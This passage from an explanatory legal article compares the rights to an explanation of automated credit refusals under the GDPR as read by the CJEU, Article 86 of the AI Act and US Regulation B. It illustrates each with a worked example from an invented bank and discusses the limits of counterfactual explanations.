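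The CJEU instead held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. However complex the system is, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The court also held that the main purpose of this information is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

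Handing over a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court also quoted the authorities' guidelines to the effect that a company need not disclose its full algorithm. A formula is therefore neither enough nor always necessary. (The invented bank's one-line formula might be simple enough to count as an explanation.)

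In the passage closest to Wachter and colleagues' proposal, the CJEU said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far changes in her data would have altered the result. This describes a counterfactual explanation without using the term. But the CJEU did not require such an explanation, and it did not ask for the smallest change or the fewest changes. The court also wants people to understand which of their data a company used, and a sentence that mentions only income would not tell the applicant that the bank used her age and debts. One sparse counterfactual is therefore probably not enough on its own.

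Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secrets, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A bank that fears several counterfactuals would reveal its formula therefore cannot decide alone to withhold them.

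### What remains of the 2017 reading

Wachter and colleagues' central claim, that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation, no longer holds. Nor does their view that Article 15 requires only general information with no particular connection to contesting a decision. Recital 71 is still not binding, but the CJEU used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

Wachter et al. were right that a company can explain a decision without opening the black box, and the CJEU's remark about variations in the data supports their view that counterfactuals suit the GDPR. They were also right about the limits of the law. The right the court described covers decisions under Article 22, so it excludes decisions with minor effects and those in which a person plays a real part. The SCHUFA judgment only makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having one company score people and another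 refuse them. Neither judgment requires a company to advise people on how to get a better result next time. Providing unconditional counterfactuals for every decision would therefore still go beyond what the law requires.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a second regulation alongside its amendments to the AI Act. The draft article would state when companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The safeguards in paragraph 3 would remain. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, the European Parliament was still considering the draft in mid-August 2026, and more negotiations were likely before a final version.

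### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision is not fully automated (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*). The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

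Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, says AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Kowalski reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, they remain high-risk even when a human is involved. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR right does not apply.

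People have been able to use this right, set out in Article 86, since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act as a whole began to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the postponed parts as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* places Article 86 in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it.

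However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that until December 2027 no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk, so nobody can use Article 86 against it. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed only companies' obligations, not her right. A bank that already uses its system might have a further argument. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that existing systems generally fall under the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly after the new date. The courts would have to decide whether this also limits Article 86.

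### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that her score was too low. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* describes a ruling by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, that lenders must send these notices even when someone else supplies the model. The duty comes from the Act, so it does not depend on that ruling.

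The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. The summary of its final rule (2026) lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes, but none on reasons for refusal. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test". An applicant can therefore no longer contest a refusal under Regulation B just because the lender used a neutral feature, such as a postcode, whose use disadvantages a racial group.

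A principal reason identifies a factor that counted against the applicant but, unlike a counterfactual, does not specify how much that factor would have had to change. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. One method the commentary accepts for choosing reasons is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. This is more like computing SHAP weights than searching for the smallest change that would lead to approval.

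### One refusal under each set of rules

Suppose a third applicant asks the invented bank for a loan. Its records show that she is 30, earns £35,000 and owes £8,000, so her score is 70 − 20 + 30 = 80, and the bank refuses. She would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. If the average applicant is 42, earns £38,000 and owes £6,000, she loses 12 points for age, 6 for income and 5 for debts compared with that average.

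The table shows roughly what the bank might write under each set of rules, ignoring differences in currency and standard legal wording. The Article 86 wording is for a case in which a trained model produces the score and a loan officer makes the decision.

| Basis | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Wachter et al.'s proposal | "We refused your application because your income was £35,000. If it had been £45,000, we would have offered you the loan." |
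| GDPR, Article 15, on request | "A computer scored your application using your income (£35,000), debts (£8,000) and age (30). Income and age raise the score, and debts lower it. You scored 80 and needed 100. With an income of £45,000 and no other change, you would have got the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86, on request | "An AI system gave you a score of 80, below our usual minimum of 100. A loan officer reviewed the score and refused your application. The main elements of the decision were your age, income and debts." |
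| Regulation B | "We refused your application. The principal reasons were your age, your income and your existing debts." |

The GDPR notice is the longest because it has to cover the procedure as well as the result. Its last sentence gives the kind of information that the CJEU said a national court could accept. The notice does not mention the right to contest, and the CJEU did not decide whether it must.

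The American notice includes age, which the counterfactual omits. (Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, provided it does not count against people aged 62 or over.) A lender that sent only the counterfactual would leave out the factor that lost this applicant the most points. But she can't learn from the principal reasons what would have been enough. Even with an average income, she would have scored only 86.

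### An error the counterfactual does not mention

Suppose this applicant paid off her debts last year and the bank never updated its records. With the correct figure she would have scored 70 + 30 = 100 and got the loan, so the error alone caused the refusal. As in the earlier example of a wrongly recorded debt, the counterfactual about income leads her to check a figure that is correct.

"With no debts, you would have got the loan" would have been just as true and just as sparse, but the search looks for the nearest change. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debts, the extra £10,000 of income is a distance of 1 and clearing £8,000 of debt is a distance of 2. Wachter and colleagues argue that this distance suits checking records because it matches a standard statistical model of errors. Under that model, large errors are less likely than small ones, but a bank can easily make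 a large error by missing a repayment or mixing up two customers.

She would do better with the GDPR notice, which shows £8,000 next to "debts". She could have that figure corrected under Article 16 and then contest the decision. The American notice lists debts without an amount, so it might prompt her to ask about them. If the bank had listed only the two largest reasons, it would not have mentioned debts.

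Listing every recorded value works for three features but not for the tens of thousands of items some companies hold. With that many items, a counterfactual can at least identify a few worth checking, and a varied set of counterfactuals can identify more. The applicant could also propose the change herself. Wachter and colleagues note that their method is compatible with a 2014 proposal by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect. This applicant could then set her debts to zero and learn that she was refused the loan because of the mistake.

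Someone may also want to contest a decision based on accurate data. The applicant might object if the bank favours older customers, but she couldn't learn this from the counterfactual about income. She also can't tell whether the bank has told her the truth. CK received a score that didn't match the one that led to her refusal, and the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

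A bank could accidentally make a similar mistake by computing a counterfactual on a model it has retrained since the refusal. Wachter and colleagues recommend either computing counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keeping a copy of the model. Since the CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", a bank that does neither may be unable to give a lawful explanation later.
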